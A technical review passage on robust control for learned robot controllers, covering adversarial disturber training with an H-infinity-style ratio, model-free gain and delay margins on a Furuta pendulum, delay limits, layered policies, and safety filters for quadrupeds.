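### A learned opponent with a bounded ratio

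Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, used an adversary throughout training and borrowed a condition from H-infinity control to keep the contest stable. Their "disturber" network sees the state of a four-legged robot and chooses a force of up to 100 newtons. The cost is the amount by which the robot's task reward falls short of its maximum. Training requires that, on average,

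cost < η × size of the force

where the designer chooses η. The disturber earns the cost minus η times the force, so a stronger push pays only if it does enough extra damage.

In simulation, a policy trained with the disturber but without this condition failed immediately on every terrain. Long and colleagues also froze four finished policies, including their own, and trained a new disturber against each. Their policy withstood many attacks, while the other three failed at the first. This test suits their policy, which had trained against the same kind of disturber. In 32 simulated runs of a harder task, walking on the hind legs, it fell less often than a policy trained with random pushes. The hardware evidence consists of demonstrations in which the real robot withstands hits from 3 and 5 kg balls and walks on a greased surface. Another clip shows the manufacturer's MPC on the greased surface.

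The ratio of cost to force resembles an H-infinity norm, but the norm is the largest ratio over all disturbances, and training measures the ratio for one disturber at a time. The balancing robot shows how much this matters. With the gain −1.1 it follows x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + w(t), and the energy of the tilt divided by the energy of the push depends on the pattern of pushes:

| Pushes | Energy ratio |
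|---|---|
| Alternating left and right | 0.51 |
| Random | 1.19 |
| Steady, in one direction | 2.78 |

The last value is the square of the norm. A disturber that had learned only to alternate would produce a ratio less than a fifth as large. A measured ratio is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case, and a guarantee requires an upper bound.

A walking robot's tracking error is never exactly zero, even when nobody pushes it. The ratio of error to disturbance force therefore grows without limit as the force approaches zero, so the largest ratio over all disturbances is infinite for every policy. The H-infinity norm avoids this problem because it assumes a linear system that starts from rest, which has no error without a disturbance.

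Long and colleagues prove that the long-run cost stays within η times the force if the cost minus η times the force is always smaller than the expected drop in a value function, which plays the role of stored energy. But this condition must hold in every state the robot keeps visiting, while training enforces it only on average over a batch of simulated states. The theorem also applies only to the particular disturber in the formula, and to the simulator rather than the real robot.

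Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, train with a similar ratio, the accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared force. They state that this gives no formal H-infinity guarantee. Their adversary benefits from a stronger push only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. On a simulated double pendulum, their policy had the lowest cost at every force tested, including one beyond the training range, and in eight of nine combinations of wrong masses. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. Like the results of Long and colleagues, these results support using the method in training, but the bound has not been proved.

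### Measuring a margin without a model

An engineer can measure some margins directly, without equations for the policy or the plant. In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) multiply the controller's command by a factor, or feed the controller old measurements, and test how much of this the loop tolerates. This resembles the experiment of Ziegler and Nichols, who raised the gain of a PID loop until it oscillated. A binary search finds the delay margin among 31 candidate delays in five tests.

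Turchetta and colleagues used these margins to tune the four gains of a controller for a Furuta pendulum, which balances on the end of a rotating arm. They used a statistical model to predict the reward and margin of untried gains and to choose which to test next. The search produced controllers ranging from high reward with little margin to low reward with a large margin, and they picked one near the middle. They repeated this process five times in simulation for each method and tested every controller five times on the real pendulum. The table gives the share of runs in which the pendulum fell.

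| Test on the real pendulum | Tuned for reward only | Reward and delay margin | Reward and gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise in the motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise in the angle readings | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Pendulum 2 grams heavier | 100% | 84% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 25 runs across only five controllers, so the evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large to be chance. The gain margin here was the lower gain margin, which is how far the command can shrink before the pendulum falls. It may have worked better than the delay margin because it was easier to measure accurately.

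They also tuned two controllers directly on the hardware, one for reward only and one with a gain margin. With 9 extra grams on the pendulum, the reward-only controller failed in all five runs, while the one with a gain margin did not fail in any. With 5 extra grams and added noise, neither failed, and the reward-only controller had the better reward.

These margins are estimates without a formal error bound. Each run lasted five seconds, and a loop counted as stable if the pendulum stayed nearly upright in the last second. Such a short test can miss a slowly growing instability, so Turchetta and colleagues reran promising controllers for longer and discarded some.

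The measurement also has the same weakness as other gain and delay margins, because it changes one quantity at a time and starts near the resting point. On a robot with twelve motors, scaling every command by the same factor would miss the effect of opposite errors in different motors, like those that make Doyle's satellite tumble. Still, the result is in the same units that engineers use to specify margins for aircraft and rockets, and a measurement on the hardware includes effects that no one has modelled.

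### The driver and the engineer

*The driver and the engineer* (2020) compares reinforcement learning to a racing driver and robust control to the team's engineer, and treats the two as complementary. On this view, even if a learned policy controls the machine, engineers need robust control to choose and place the sensors, motors and computers, to diagnose failures, and to recognize a machine that no controller could handle well. The paper suggests that these uses may already have mattered more in practice than controller design.

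Delay in the sensors, computer and motors limits how robust a linear controller can be. A body that topples like a pendulum 0.4 metres tall has an unstable pole at about 5 rad/s, so with a total delay of τ seconds, the peak of |T| is at least e^(5τ) for every linear controller. This bound is 1.2 for a delay of 40 milliseconds and 2.7 for 200 milliseconds. With the longer delay, no linear controller can be robust to an unknown relative error of 37% at all frequencies. A faster computer lowers the bound by reducing the delay, but more training doesn't change it.

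No single fixed linear uncertainty set is usable for a running robot. A leg can't push the body while its foot is in the air, so a set that includes the loss of all contact contains an unstable plant on which the motors have no effect, and no controller can stabilize it. A set without that plant leaves out what happens whenever the robot leaves the ground. A roboticist could conclude more broadly that robots with contact have no usable uncertainty set, which would leave robust control with little to work with. Lee and Lee come close to this view when they call H-infinity games intractable beyond low-dimensional systems.

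But engineers can state some bounds, so the reply goes too far if it means that nobody can. Shi and colleagues limited the orientation error to 3 degrees because they had measured errors of that size. Engineers can also bound delays, loads and motor strength. These bounds define explicit uncertainty sets, but the field lacks a method for proving properties of a walking robot that hold for every member of them.

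### A policy above a conventional loop

Many learned policies use a conventional controller. The network outputs target joint angles, and a PD loop (a PID controller without the integral term) converts them into torques.

*Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) gives the conventional controller a much larger role. This model-based controller can keep a four-legged robot trotting without the learned policy. The policy adjusts the controller's targets for body motion, contact forces, footholds and gait timing, and the conventional layers follow them at high frequency. Over a grid of simulated disturbances, the robot survived 77% of the time with the policy and 50% without it. The foothold adjustments contributed most to survival.

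*Residual MPC* (2025) blends a learned policy with an MPC on a humanoid. It compares the blend with the MPC alone and with a purely learned policy, using the same rewards, disturbances and randomization wherever possible. Kunapuli and colleagues call for this kind of equal treatment.

Layering makes a guarantee easier if the engineer limits the policy's influence. Let the balancing robot keep its gain of −1.1 and add a learned correction r:

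x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + r(t)

If |r| never exceeds R, r acts like any other bounded disturbance, and the tilt ends up within about 1.7R whatever the network does. If the network's gain from x to r is below 0.6, the loop is stable by the small-gain theorem. Without any limit, r = 0.7x is enough to make the robot fall, even though the lower loop alone is stable. The guarantee also requires a model of the lower loop, which for a walking robot must again include contact.

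Robust control can also be used in a filter between the policy and the motors, which changes a command when it would lead to a fall. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests such a filter on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An adversary could push anywhere on the robot's body with up to 50 newtons. The walking policy stayed safe in 16% of runs without the filter and in all 50 runs with it. Fifty successes are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6% against this adversary, and a different adversary might cause more failures. The filter is itself a neural network trained on simulated attacks, so, like the policy it protects, it has no formal guarantee of safety.
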